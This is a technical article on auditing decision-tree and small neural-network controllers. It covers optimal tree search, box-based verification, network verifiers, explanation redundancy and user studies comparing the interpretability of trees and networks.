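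SYMPOL's trees had a depth limit of seven, which allows 255 nodes, and averaged 50.5 nodes after redundant branches were removed. Distilled trees with a depth limit of eight averaged 291.6 nodes and often did worse. On the pendulum task, SYMPOL scored −323, the distilled tree −854 and the neural network −191. SYMPOL beat the network by 0.95 to 0.76 in a grid world with lava, but in Lunar Lander it scored −57 and the network 241.

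One of the small trees revealed a fault in an agent that had learned to cross a room to a goal without stepping into lava. The agent always succeeded in training, but Marton and colleagues saw from its tree that it was essentially following the wall and ignoring the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then trained a new tree with random positions, and it solved the changed rooms. This is better evidence for small trees than a node count, because reading the tree led to a correct prediction of failure. But the researchers read the tree themselves, and they knew what to look for because the room is a standard test for this kind of fault.

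### Searching for the best tree of a given size

If a pruned or directly trained tree performs badly, the engineer can't tell whether the size limit or the method is the cause. An exhaustive search can settle this for small problems. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) tries every tree up to a given size, using a fixed list of possible thresholds. The search needs only a way to run each tree on the system, not a mathematical model of it.

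The number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of tests. With 40 possible tests and two actions, there are 40³ × 2⁴, or about a million, ways to fill in a tree shape with three tests. With six tests there are 40⁶ × 2⁷, or about 524 billion. The search avoids most of them by using the results of each run to rule out other trees. Suppose a cooling tree tests whether the room is at or above 24 °C, and the lowest reading that passes the test during the run is 26.3 °C. Thresholds of 25 and 26 °C would have given the same results throughout, so the search can skip to 27 °C.

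Finding the best tree for balancing a pole took 0.1 seconds on average with up to three tests and 40 seconds with up to six. Using 20 thresholds per variable instead of 5 lengthened one search from 6 seconds to more than 7 minutes.

The search either finds the best tree for the listed thresholds and chosen starting states or proves that no tree of that size can do the job. This guarantee does not cover other starting states, and it holds only for systems without randomness. A cooling plant in unpredictable weather would not qualify, but an engineer could run the search on a simulation that uses a fixed weather record.

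*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents dtPAYNT, a program that can handle randomness but needs a model that gives the probability of every possible next state. It starts with the group of all trees up to a chosen depth. For each state, it lists every action that at least one tree in the group would take there, then computes the best policy that uses only these actions. If even this policy can't beat the best tree so far, the program discards the whole group. If some tree in the group can represent the policy, that tree becomes the new best. Otherwise, the program splits the group in two and examines each part.

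In one small maze, a robot has to reach an exit, and each move has a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring square. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree with a depth of four. The best tree with a depth of two takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more, because it steers the robot away from a corner with a staircase-shaped wall and gives poor moves if the robot slips into it. A tree that copied the best policy would also have to reproduce that policy's moves in the corner.

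On larger problems, dtPAYNT usually reached its 20-minute limit before it could prove its tree was the best. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used it to shrink existing trees one branch at a time. For a model of a network protocol with 1.5 million states, they cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 (473 nodes to 45) and lost less than 1% of the performance. For another protocol, with the same loss, they cut the tree only from 841 tests to 452, which would still be far too large to compare leaf by leaf.

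Xiong and colleagues' method improves a tree in rounds, each time finding the best tree for the future rewards estimated from the previous round. It is guaranteed to find the best tree overall only under certain conditions, one of which is that some tree within the size limit can match the best possible policy. With at most eight leaves and an hour of computing, the method came close to a perfect score of 1 on two wireless-network models. On a third network model, it scored about −0.01 from a random start but 0.64 when it started from a tree found by an older method. Xiong's method scored almost 0 on two versions of the protocol that dtPAYNT handled well. The two groups set up their tests differently, but a low score from one search method is weak evidence that no good small tree exists.

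Better fitting alone probably explains only part of the saving. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared optimal trees with ordinary greedy ones on 165 labelled datasets. At equal depths of up to four, the optimal trees were 1–2% more accurate on new data. The right answers in those tests are fixed, whereas a controller can often earn nearly the same reward with a different, simpler policy.

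### Moving complexity out of the node count

Designers can also reduce the number of nodes by making the test at each node more complex, for example with oblique splits, which combine several variables. An oblique split makes the audit easier if it tests a familiar quantity, such as the difference between two temperatures. But if it adds up 50 weighted sensor readings, nobody can judge by eye whether the test is sensible.

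Another option is to put a formula in each leaf instead of a fixed output. Paleja, Niu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, varied how many variables these formulas could use. For Lunar Lander, they report:

| What each leaf holds | Leaves | Numbers in the policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outputs | 32 | 157 | 192 |
| Formulas with one variable | 8 | 69 | 190 |
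| Formulas with two variables | 8 | 101 | 258 |
| Formulas with three variables | 8 | 133 | 276 |
| Formulas with all variables | 8 | 165 | 301 |

One-variable formulas reduce both the leaves and the numbers in the policy, with almost no change in reward, so they probably make it easier to audit. When the formulas use all the variables, the policy has a quarter as many leaves as the fixed-output version but slightly more numbers. If each of the seven tests takes three numbers, the other 144 are in the leaf formulas. To follow one decision, an auditor then has to work through three easy tests and two long sums. Within a leaf, it is easy to check whether an output rises with a variable, but the auditor still has to check for jumps between leaves.

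The extra numbers don't always increase the reward. In a simulated driving task with several lanes, a tree with 16 fixed-output leaves needed 77 numbers and got a reward of 1,272. A tree with full formulas in its 16 leaves needed 2,189 numbers and got 1,249.

A tree can also be smaller if a neural network first condenses the raw inputs into a few features. This hides complexity when the features have no known meaning, as with the unnamed inputs of the Ms. Pac-Man tree. Features that describe visible objects, which Kohler and colleagues used instead of raw pixels for their Atari policies, are better because an operator can compare a reported position with the screen. Someone still has to check that the software finds the objects reliably.

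Hierarchies split a policy into levels. In the nine chess trees that Shapiro built with experts, every level was a small tree that a reader could inspect. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree only at the top level. For a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, a tree with 64 leaves chooses one of 16 learned "skills", and a neural network then controls the arm for ten steps. The arm completed an average of 3.25 out of four jobs, compared with 2.11 for an ordinary tree with 987 leaves. A top-level tree with a depth of three still averaged 3.03.

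An auditor can see from this tree when the robot switches skills, but not how it will move. The skills have numbers instead of names, and the researchers had to run each one separately to learn which jobs it could do. A cooling controller built this way might choose "free cooling" for a clear reason and still set the wrong pump speed. The audit would be easier only if engineers could test each skill thoroughly or replace the network below the tree with readable rules.

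dtPAYNT moves some complexity out of the tree in a less obvious way. If a leaf names an action that is unavailable in the current state, the controller picks an available one at random. This lets the tree ignore which actions are available where, and for two very large models a single leaf was enough for the best possible score. In a plant, an auditor would also need the list of available actions, and many operators would presumably object to a controller that sometimes chooses at random.

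### When a small tree is enough

On some tasks, keeping a policy small does not reduce its performance. Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies of several kinds and found that simpler ones did not necessarily perform worse and sometimes performed better. On classic control problems such as balancing a pole, the distilled policies almost always matched the original networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues give three reasons why a small tree can be enough for a large system: a good policy may visit only a few of the states, many states may offer only one action, and in others any available action may be good enough.

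The evidence for an unavoidable trade-off comes mainly from simulated robots with continuous forces at several joints, such as half-cheetah, and from harder balancing tasks, such as swinging up a pole. Kohler and colleagues also found that their copies performed worse on average than the original networks for simulated robots and Atari games. No single type of policy gave the best balance of simplicity and reward on every task.

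Most of these results show only what a particular method achieved, so they can exaggerate the trade-off between size and performance. Small trees can land the craft in Lunar Lander, even though SYMPOL scored −57. A pruned tree with 32 leaves scored 206, and a tree from Paleja and colleagues with 32 fixed-output leaves scored 192. Those two trees could vary the thrust continuously, which may explain part of the gap, but the training method probably matters too. The trade-off is real in the maze, where no tree with a depth of two can do better than 13.3 steps.

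Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on which states it occurs in. A 1% drop in average reward could mean slightly higher energy use every day or one badly overheated server room a year. Before accepting the smaller tree, the engineer should compare the two policies in the states where their actions differ, starting with the dangerous ones.

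## What a computer can check in a tree too large to read

If the smallest tree that runs a plant well still has hundreds of leaves, nobody can compare them all by eye, but a computer can, because an axis-aligned tree amounts to a list of boxes, each with one action. A computer can therefore check some properties of the whole policy exactly, including the one that exposes the fault in the cooling tree, but someone has to specify which properties to check.

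### A tree as a list of boxes

A program turns a leaf into a box by starting with an unlimited range for every variable and narrowing one range at each test on the path to that leaf. In the original cooling tree, the box for the 30% leaf covers room temperatures above 27 °C, outside temperatures of 20 °C or below, and any load. The boxes don't overlap, and together they cover every state.

Suppose the operators want an output of at least 50% whenever the room is above 27 °C. The program searches for every box that contains such a state and finds two, with outputs of 100% and 30%. The second box breaks the rule, and the program can print a state from it as a counterexample, such as a room at 28 °C, outside air at 10 °C and a load of 60 kW. If both boxes had passed, the program would have proved that the rule holds for all states.

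Checking that output never falls as the room warms requires pairs of boxes. Two states that differ only in room temperature can lie in different boxes only if those boxes overlap in both outside air and load. The cooling tree tests room temperature once, so the program compares the three boxes below 27 °C with the two above it:

| Output in the cooler box | Output in the warmer box | Overlap in outside air and load? | Result |
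|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | Yes | Rises |
| 70% | 30% | No | Nothing to compare |
| 40% | 100% | No | Nothing to compare |
| 40% | 30% | Yes | Falls |
| 20% | 100% | Yes | Rises |
| 20% | 30% | Yes | Rises |

The fourth row shows the fault. The larger building controller has 1,646 leaves, which make about 1.35 million pairs of leaves. A computer needs to compare only a few numbers for each pair, so it should finish within seconds.

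The same method finds every state in which a pruned tree and its original disagree. The program looks for pairs of boxes, one from each tree, that overlap but have different actions. For trees with 32 and 1,024 leaves, it checks 32,768 pairs. Oblique splits give the regions sloping sides, so testing for overlap takes a little more mathematics, but the method still works.

To check the rule that a cold room must get a target above its own temperature, the program should test every leaf whose box overlaps the cold region. The pseudocode printed by An and colleagues tests only boxes that lie entirely outside the comfort range, although their text suggests a check of every leaf that could apply. In winter the comfort range starts at 20 °C, so the printed check would miss a leaf that covers rooms from 19 to 21 °C and sets a target of 18 °C.

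### Adding a model of the plant

The boxes give the policy's action in each state, but to check what happens to the plant afterwards, a solver also needs equations for how the plant moves from one state to the next. Bastani and colleagues had such equations for their simplified Pong, whose state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree's action is constant within each box, so every step is a linear calculation once the box and any bounce are known.

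The researchers wrote up to 40 steps of the game as one long formula. They used Z3, a general-purpose solver, to check whether any ball that starts in the upper half of the screen could fail to return there within those steps. If no ball could, the controller would never lose, because the same result would apply again after each return.

Z3 found a losing case for the 31-node tree. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. The researchers used this case to find a region where the tree took a clearly poor action, and they added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer one there. Z3 then proved that the controller never loses, and it proved the same when the researchers instead lengthened the paddle slightly. Each run took about five seconds or less.

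The original network, which had 600 neurons according to slides by Bastani and colleagues, did not lose from that starting position, so copying it had apparently introduced the fault. The researchers could not tell whether the network lost from other positions.

A formula for 40 steps contains 40 copies of the policy. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) notes that this can make the problem intractable when the policy is a neural network. A solver can instead check a few steps at a time and carry forward an estimate of all the states the system could have reached. This is often faster, but the estimate must not leave out any reachable state, so it tends to include extra ones. These accumulate, and the solver may fail to prove a property that is true.

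Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the full Atari version of Pong, so they checked only the policy. They measured its robustness, which is how far the readings can shift from a given state before the action changes. In the cooling tree, a room at 26 °C with outside air at 25 °C and a load of 60 kW gets an output of 70%. The output changes only if the room temperature shifts by 1 °C, the outside temperature by 5 °C or the load by 20 kW, so the action stays the same with errors of up to one unit in every reading. For a large tree, a program computes the distance from the state to each box with a different action and keeps the smallest.

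| Policy | Time to measure robustness at one state |
|---|---|
| 769-node tree from VIPER | Under 3 seconds |
| 7,967-node tree from DAgger | 36 to 40 seconds |
| Neural network, using the Reluplex verifier | 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and one state unfinished after an hour |

The larger tree had about ten times as many nodes and took about 13 times as long to check, so size is much less of an obstacle for the program than for a reader. The comparison with the network is rougher, because the researchers trained that network separately from the one the tree had copied and tested only five states. The times also date from 2018.

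### Network verifiers since 2018

Many current neural network verifiers start with a box of possible inputs and calculate upper and lower limits on what the network can output anywhere inside it. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the box and recalculates the limits for each part. In effect, it has to construct boxes for each new question, whereas a decision tree's splits already divide the possible inputs into boxes.

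Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven of these tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The test networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. In one set of problems, the tools had to prove safety conditions over the whole permitted state space of nine control tasks, which had two to six state variables. In another, they had to determine whether a network's predictions for a power grid could badly violate limits on lines, generators or voltages. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition. MATLAB users have been able to run it since 2026, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* applies it to networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

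Verifiers make mistakes too. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, the second-placed tool gave five answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave none. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. Engineers should replay a counterexample on the hardware that will run the controller.

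Proving how a network affects the system it controls over time remains harder. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 control problems, using networks with at most 1,000 neurons. The tools took 0.1 to 3 seconds to prove that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. For a small four-rotor aircraft climbing to a set height, one tool took 58 minutes and another could not complete the proof. No tool proved that a spacecraft docks safely from all the required starting states, although simulations looked fine. In one attempt, the estimated set of reachable states grew out of control.

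### Questions that are quick for trees and hard for networks

Better software may not remove the difference between trees and networks entirely. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and proved how hard it is for a computer to answer several questions about a single decision:

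| Question | Decision trees | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to alter the decision? | Quick | Believed intractable |
| Are these particular inputs enough to guarantee it? | Quick | Believed intractable |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | Quick | Believed intractable |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Believed intractable | Believed harder still |

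"Quick" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Believed" is necessary because these results rely on standard but unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

A program can quickly find the fewest inputs that would have to change to alter a tree's answer. It visits every leaf with a different answer and counts the changes needed to reach it. A neural network has no such list of leaves, and in the worst case every known method needs a search that can double in size with each extra input.

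Trees make every question in the table easy except the one in the last row. That question is quick to answer for a single weighted sum, the simplest kind of formula, but the counting question is hard, so Barceló and colleagues could not rank trees and formulas overall. Under further assumptions, they also proved that deeper networks are harder to question than shallower ones, for example networks with 36 layers compared with 6.

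These results describe how the work grows with model size for the hardest network of each size, so they are a poor guide to a small network. A network with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible input combinations, so a computer can try them all. Sensor readings are usually continuous, but a similar argument applies to the common type of neuron that outputs either zero or a weighted sum. Ten such neurons have at most 1,024 combinations of "off" and "on", and within each combination the network is a linear formula.

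A "quick" check of a tree is also quick only relative to the tree's size. If a tree needs a million leaves to copy a network, visiting every leaf could be more work than checking the network directly. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they studied worst cases and single decisions, and that most definitions of interpretability involve human judgement, which their proofs leave out.

A technically correct answer can also be useless. For example, an operator learns nothing about the plant from being told that the output would change if the outside air were 35 °C during a snowstorm. *Hard to Explain* (2024) addresses this problem by studying similar questions for inputs that resemble the data a model normally receives.

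### Conditions that make no difference

The natural explanation for a tree's decision is the path that led to it, but some conditions on that path may be irrelevant. Take an invented tree that stops a machine if either the pressure or the temperature is high:

```
Is the pressure high?
├─ yes: stop
└─ no:  Is the temperature high?
        ├─ yes: stop
        └─ no:  run
```

When only the temperature is high, the path reads "the pressure is not high and the temperature is high, so stop". The first condition makes no difference, since the machine would stop at any pressure. An operator who took the path literally might think normal pressure was part of the reason for stopping. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) found the same redundancy in a two-test tree from a textbook.

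Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that even the smallest correct tree can have paths with tests that are not needed to justify the decision. If a machine should stop when any of 20 alarms is on, every correct tree has a path that finds 19 alarms off before it finds the last one on, although that last alarm alone justifies stopping.

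They also measured how common the problem is, using 67 public datasets and two programs that fit trees. On average, 32.1% of paths contained at least one irrelevant variable with one program and 46.9% with the other. The share exceeded 85% in some trees, and was between 55% and 75% in published examples of trees that researchers had optimised to be small.

The effect can be large in deep trees. In a tree with 9,969 nodes, one path had a length of 48, but nine variables were enough to guarantee its outcome. Part of that reduction probably comes from repeated tests of the same variable, which a reader could merge into a single range.

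A simple program can remove the irrelevant variables from a path. It frees each variable in turn, letting it take any value, and checks whether a leaf with a different action becomes reachable. If not, it drops the variable. In the example above, freeing the pressure still leads only to "stop", but freeing the temperature as well makes "run" reachable, so the temperature stays. A path with 18 variables in a 100-leaf tree would need at most 1,800 leaf checks.

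Nothing more can be dropped from the resulting explanation, though a different order might have given a shorter one. Finding the shortest explanation is hard even for trees. Izza and colleagues needed at most 0.4 seconds to process a whole tree from one program and 5.4 seconds for a tree from the other.

These trees classified records and did not control anything. A variable can become irrelevant only if several leaves share an action, so controllers with few actions, such as on and off, probably have more redundant paths than controllers with a different output at nearly every leaf. A control-room display could show the shortened explanation instead of the full path, but the tree would stay the same size, and an engineer editing it would still need to see every test.

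### What people still have to decide

Someone has to choose which properties to check, and a good score does not show which ones matter. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree that earned a perfect reward for balancing a pole on a cart. They then tried to prove that the system was stable, meaning that it settles back to its goal after a small disturbance, and found that neither the tree nor its network was stable. The reward had required only that the pole not fall. They next trained a three-node tree to copy a conventional controller designed for stability, and proved that this tree was stable near the upright position.

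People also have to decide whether to trust the model of the system the tree controls. The Pong proof assumes that the ball moves without friction and never moves too slowly up or down the screen. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up in another version of the cart and pole, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified equations.

To check the building controller, An and colleagues estimated comfort with a thermal model learned from past data. The same kind of model had helped choose the actions that the tree was trained to copy. If the thermal model underestimates how fast a room cools in high wind, the tree may heat too little and still pass the check. Testing the tree against a separate simulator or data held back from training would be stronger evidence.

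An engineer also has to interpret a counterexample. The state it describes may be impossible in the real plant, in which case the engineer should narrow the property. If the state is possible, the fault could lie in the policy, the equipment or the property. For example, one of the two Pong repairs changed the tree and the other changed the paddle.

An and colleagues' program automatically repaired any leaf that failed the check for cold rooms by replacing its target with the middle of the comfort range. This guarantees that a cold room is heated, but they acknowledge that it ignores the risk of overshooting. After any repair, the engineer should rerun every check, because a change that fixes one property can break another.

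### Language models as auditors

A language model can read a tree with thousands of nodes without getting tired, so it might suggest properties that the engineers have missed. There is little evidence that it would find faults. Singh and colleagues and Poché and colleagues used language models as readers in their 2026 experiments, but neither group planted a fault in a controller to see whether a model would notice it.

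Combining a language model with an exact check would make more sense. The language model could read the tree and the plant's manuals and propose properties for a box-checking program to test. A wrong proposal would do little harm, because the program would return a counterexample for an engineer to examine. The language model could also summarise the tree in plain sentences, and the program could check every sentence precise enough to test. For example, the program would refute a summary's claim that the faulty cooling tree "cools at least as much when the room is warmer", which a reader might accept because it sounds right.

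The engineer would still have to read each formal property before relying on a proof. Suppose an operator asks that output never fall as the room warms, and the language model adds the condition "when the outside air is above 20 °C". The faulty cooling tree passes that check, because its fault occurs only when the outside air is cooler than that. If the language model instead writes "output must rise with every increase in room temperature", even the repaired tree fails, because its output is constant within each box.

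## A large tree compared with a small neural network

A computer can check every part of a large tree or of a neural network with only a few dozen weights. At that size, verification speed is no reason to prefer either one, so the choice depends on what people can do with them. Lipton argues that a deep tree may be no easier for people to understand than a compact network, although many researchers assume that trees are easier.

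### The argument and the reply

Lipton's argument has four steps:

1. To understand a model fully, a person should be able to work through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time.
2. "Reasonable" is a matter of opinion, but human limits keep it within bounds.
3. A tree can grow beyond those bounds.
4. A neural network can be small enough to stay within them.

Lipton says only that a deep decision tree "could" be less transparent than a compact neural network, and does not say how deep or how compact.

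The third step is obviously true if the person has to read the whole tree. It is much weaker if they only have to trace one decision, since even a balanced tree with about 10¹⁵ leaves needs only 50 tests to reach any one of them. Lipton's argument therefore applies mainly to understanding a whole policy.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, also states that a system with too many rules is not simulatable, however simple the rules are, while a network with a single neuron is. A single neuron is an easy case because it only computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. Such a network could control the pump that runs whenever y is greater than x, and it would be easier to audit than the 50-leaf staircase tree.

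The best reply to Lipton is that the parts of a tree have meanings, unlike most parts of a network. An operator can understand "is the room above 27 °C?" without seeing the rest of the tree. A weight of 0.31 between two hidden neurons (those between the inputs and the outputs) means nothing by itself. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) copies a ship-docking controller into trees with a formula in each leaf. These trees are simulatable only if they are not too deep, but every part remains understandable "even if they grow big". Under the 2019 survey's definition, a simulatable model must also have understandable parts, so a network whose hidden neurons mean nothing to the reader is not simulatable, however small it is.

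This reply is right about most networks, but it overstates the difference. In a staircase tree, the literal meaning of "is x above 0.48?" is clear, yet no engineer could say why the threshold is 0.48. Some neurons also have a sensible meaning. For example, a neuron could output how many degrees warmer the room is than the outside air, or zero if the room is cooler, and operators already think in such terms. The meaning usually gets lost in the next layer, where a neuron may add that difference to three other quantities, some with negative weights.

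### Ten comparisons or forty multiplications

Suppose a controller has four sensor readings and two actions, "fan on" and "fan off". One version is a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves. The other is a network with two hidden layers of four neurons each. Each hidden neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs either the total or zero, whichever is larger. Two output neurons then compute a score for each action from the last four hidden neurons, and the higher score wins. The network has

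4 × 4 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 40 weights

and 10 constants, so 50 numbers describe it completely.

| | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one decision | 10 comparisons | 40 multiplications, 40 additions and 9 comparisons |
| Parts of the whole policy | 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves | 10 neurons |
| Entries needed to print it | 3,070 | 50 |

The 3,070 entries are a variable and a threshold for each test and an action for each leaf.

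Tracing a decision through the tree would take about a minute, at roughly 6 seconds per test from the animal-tree survey. If each multiplication and its following addition took 10 seconds with a calculator, working through the network would take almost seven minutes. The reader would also be more likely to make a mistake with the network. With 99% accuracy at each step, a reader would complete all 10 comparisons correctly 90% of the time, but all 80 multiplications and additions only 45% of the time. The reader would still get the network's decision right somewhat more often than 45% of the time, because a small arithmetic error often doesn't change which score is highest.

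On paper, the network is about 60 times smaller than the tree, but much of that difference comes from how it is written. The network's eight hidden neurons have at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations of "off" and "on", each with its own linear formulas for the two scores. With one more test to compare the scores, the network is equivalent to an oblique tree with at most nine tests on a path and 512 leaves. Many of those leaves may be impossible to reach, but the network's 50 numbers can still represent hundreds of separate cases, which a person does not see just by reading the numbers.

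### The two policies on the four audit tasks

| Task | 1,024-leaf tree | 50-number network | Easier for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following one decision | Ten plain comparisons | 89 steps of arithmetic | Tree |
| Understanding the whole policy | Too many leaves to take in | Few numbers, but most mean nothing alone | Neither |
| Finding a fault | A wrong action is visible in its leaf | No single number looks wrong | Tree, given several hours |
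| Confirming a property | Often many leaf comparisons | Occasionally a short check of the weights | Depends on the property |

The tree is quicker to follow than the network, and its path also gives the operator conditions to check against the plant, such as "the room is above 27 °C and the load is above 40 kW". After working through the network's 89 steps, the operator has two scores, perhaps 3.1 for "on" and 2.7 for "off", and no obvious reason for either. Software could do the arithmetic and show how much each reading added to the winning score. That would help, but the explanation would change whenever a hidden neuron's output fell to zero or rose above it.

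Neither version gives an operator a good picture of the whole policy. The most practical approach is probably to plot the policy's behaviour and ignore its internal structure. An engineer can hold two readings fixed, vary the other two, and colour the chart by action. This works equally well for trees and networks, so it is no reason to choose a tree.

An auditor who spent about 5.7 hours judging all the tree's leaves should find a leaf that turns the fan off while the servers overheat, but not a fault like the one in the cooling tree. The network has nothing comparable to read, so the auditor has to run it on chosen states, as with a network of a million weights. Repairing the network is also riskier than editing a leaf, because changing one weight in the first layer can alter the scores in every state where the neuron it feeds is above zero.

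Confirming a property is the task where the small network can do surprisingly well. Suppose the auditor wants to prove that a warming room never causes the fan to switch off. Three conditions are enough:

- None of the four weights on room temperature is negative.
- None of the 16 weights between the two hidden layers is negative.
- Each of the last four hidden neurons has at least as large a weight for "on" as for "off".

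When these three conditions hold, warming the room can only raise the score for "on" relative to the score for "off". The proof takes 24 checks and covers every possible state, while proving the same thing for the tree by hand could take thousands of comparisons. But an ordinary trained network would rarely pass, because nothing in its training discourages negative weights. A network that fails may still have the property, and the auditor would need a verification program to find out. Engineers could impose the three conditions during training, though this might reduce the reward the network earns.

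### Forty thousand policies and no readers

Kohler and colleagues compared trees and networks without asking anyone to read them. They distilled trained networks into four kinds of policy: weighted sums, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small networks. Of the roughly 40,000 distilled policies, about 35,000 were for classic control problems such as balancing a pole, 5,000 were for simulated robots and 400 were for Atari games. The trees had at most 256 leaves. The small networks came in four sizes, labelled 2×2 to 16×16, and the 4×4 network for balancing a pole would be about as large as the 50-number network.

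The researchers rewrote every policy as plain Python code that performs one operation after another, without loops or library calls that would hide operations. They then ran the programs on identical processors, using running time per decision to estimate the effort of tracing one output and program size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. The rewriting was essential because, before it, policies of the same kind got almost the same measurements even when one had many times more parameters than another.

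Trees were simpler than networks in running time, but networks could be simpler in program size than trees with a similar number of parameters. The worked example had the same split, which supports Lipton's point that the comparison depends on which kind of simulatability matters. On both measures, the best balance of simplicity and reward came from a network in Lunar Lander and from a tree in Pong.

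These measurements reflect a computer's work more than an operator's. A processor multiplies almost as quickly as it compares, but a person does not, so running time probably understates how much easier a tree is to trace than a network. Program size counts a threshold on room temperature and a weight between two hidden neurons as equal if they have the same number of digits, even though only the threshold means something to the reader, which is the best reply to Lipton. Kohler and colleagues defend their measures partly by showing that they lead to the same conclusions as user studies, so that part of the defence depends on the quality of those studies.

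### What the user studies tested

The claim that user studies favour trees over networks has less support than its frequent repetition suggests. Kohler and colleagues write that such studies have established it, and cite four works. One, by Alex Freitas, is a self-described position paper, so it argues for a view and doesn't report an experiment. Two others are about models that classify data, including one on predicting what proteins do, so they are at best indirect evidence about controllers. Other papers cite Lipton's essay when they describe trees as the standard interpretable model, but the essay reports no experiment and denies that trees are interpretable in themselves.

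Several of the experiments described earlier found that people cope well with trees, but they compared trees with tables, rules or other trees. Two experiments also gave people neural networks.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, by far the larger study, recruited 1,000 people online and analysed answers from the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a yes-or-no answer) and a small neural network, in random order. The models had two to five inputs, labelled only with letters. Participants worked out each model's answer, then said what it would be after a change to one input. For the regression and the network, they filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add.

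| Model | Correct when tracing | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give the right answer to each question 50% of the time, so the gaps are larger than they look. If everyone who failed to work out an answer guessed, about 54% of participants traced the tree and about 20% traced the network. On the changed input, participants' results with the network could be explained by chance, even though many had just written out all of its calculations and could still see them on the screen.

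A person can step through every calculation in a network and still not know how its output would change if a reading changed slightly. Being able to calculate an output by hand may be necessary for understanding a model, but it is not enough. This is a problem for the first step of Lipton's argument.

The tree result is worse than the 97.6% accuracy in the animal-tree survey, perhaps because these participants were online workers and the inputs were called a and b. Unlike in that survey, accuracy on trees also fell as the number of operations rose, so people may make more mistakes on the long paths of a distilled tree than we would expect from the animal results.

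The researchers counted operations by running each model in Python and recording every step. A tree takes about three operations per test plus two at the end. In their example, an answer five tests down takes 17 operations, and one ten tests down takes 32. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so the researchers suggested that people may struggle above about 100 operations. Every path in the 1,024-leaf tree would take 32 operations, and even the 28-test path in a liquid-cooling tree would take only 86. The 50-number network needs 89 arithmetic steps, not counting the operations Python uses to look up each number.

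But 100 operations is not a reliable limit. Only networks had the highest operation counts, so the researchers could not tell whether people failed because of the number of operations or because the model was a network. They mention Lipton's suggestion that a small network might be easier to understand than a very large tree, but leave testing it to future work.

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) tested control policies with only 15 participants. Each person received a tree, a rule list and a neural network for balancing a pole on a cart, and predicted each policy's action in five states. People finished much faster with the tree and the list than with the network (p < 0.0001 for each), and rated both as easier to understand and use. The order of the three formats by time was nearly the same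 for everyone. The test statistic for differences in time was 26, and it would have been 30 if the order had been identical for all 15 people.

To make the task easier for participants, the researchers in this experiment reduced the network's weights to binary values and left out the activation functions, which set negative totals to zero in the fan network. Without activation functions, any network is just a set of weighted sums, so the experiment compared a small tree with a simplified formula. The tree still did better. When participants saw the real network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

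Silva and colleagues report times and ratings but not how many predictions were right, so the faster predictions may have been less accurate. They also don't report the simplified network's reward. The tree scored 499.5 out of 500 at balancing the pole, but rounding a network's weights so drastically could easily ruin its performance. A fair comparison would use policies that control the plant equally well.

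Both experiments favour trees, and the result would probably be the same for tracing decisions in a much larger tree. But neither experiment included a tree with as many as 1,024 leaves, so they provide little evidence about whether a person could understand the behaviour of a tree that size better than that of a 50-number network.

### A driving controller with 19 neurons

The best-known small network that its designers call auditable is a controller that keeps a car in its lane. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues describe it in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020). It has 19 neurons and 253 connections and was inspired by the nervous system of a tiny worm. They report that it is easier to interpret and more robust than much larger networks. Hasani says in IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving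 decision.

The 19 neurons are only the last part of the system, which has 75,000 trainable parameters in total, according to IST Austria. A larger network first turns the camera image into 32 features. An auditor who understood all 19 neurons would still need to know what those features represent, as with the unnamed inputs of the Ms. Pac-Man tree.

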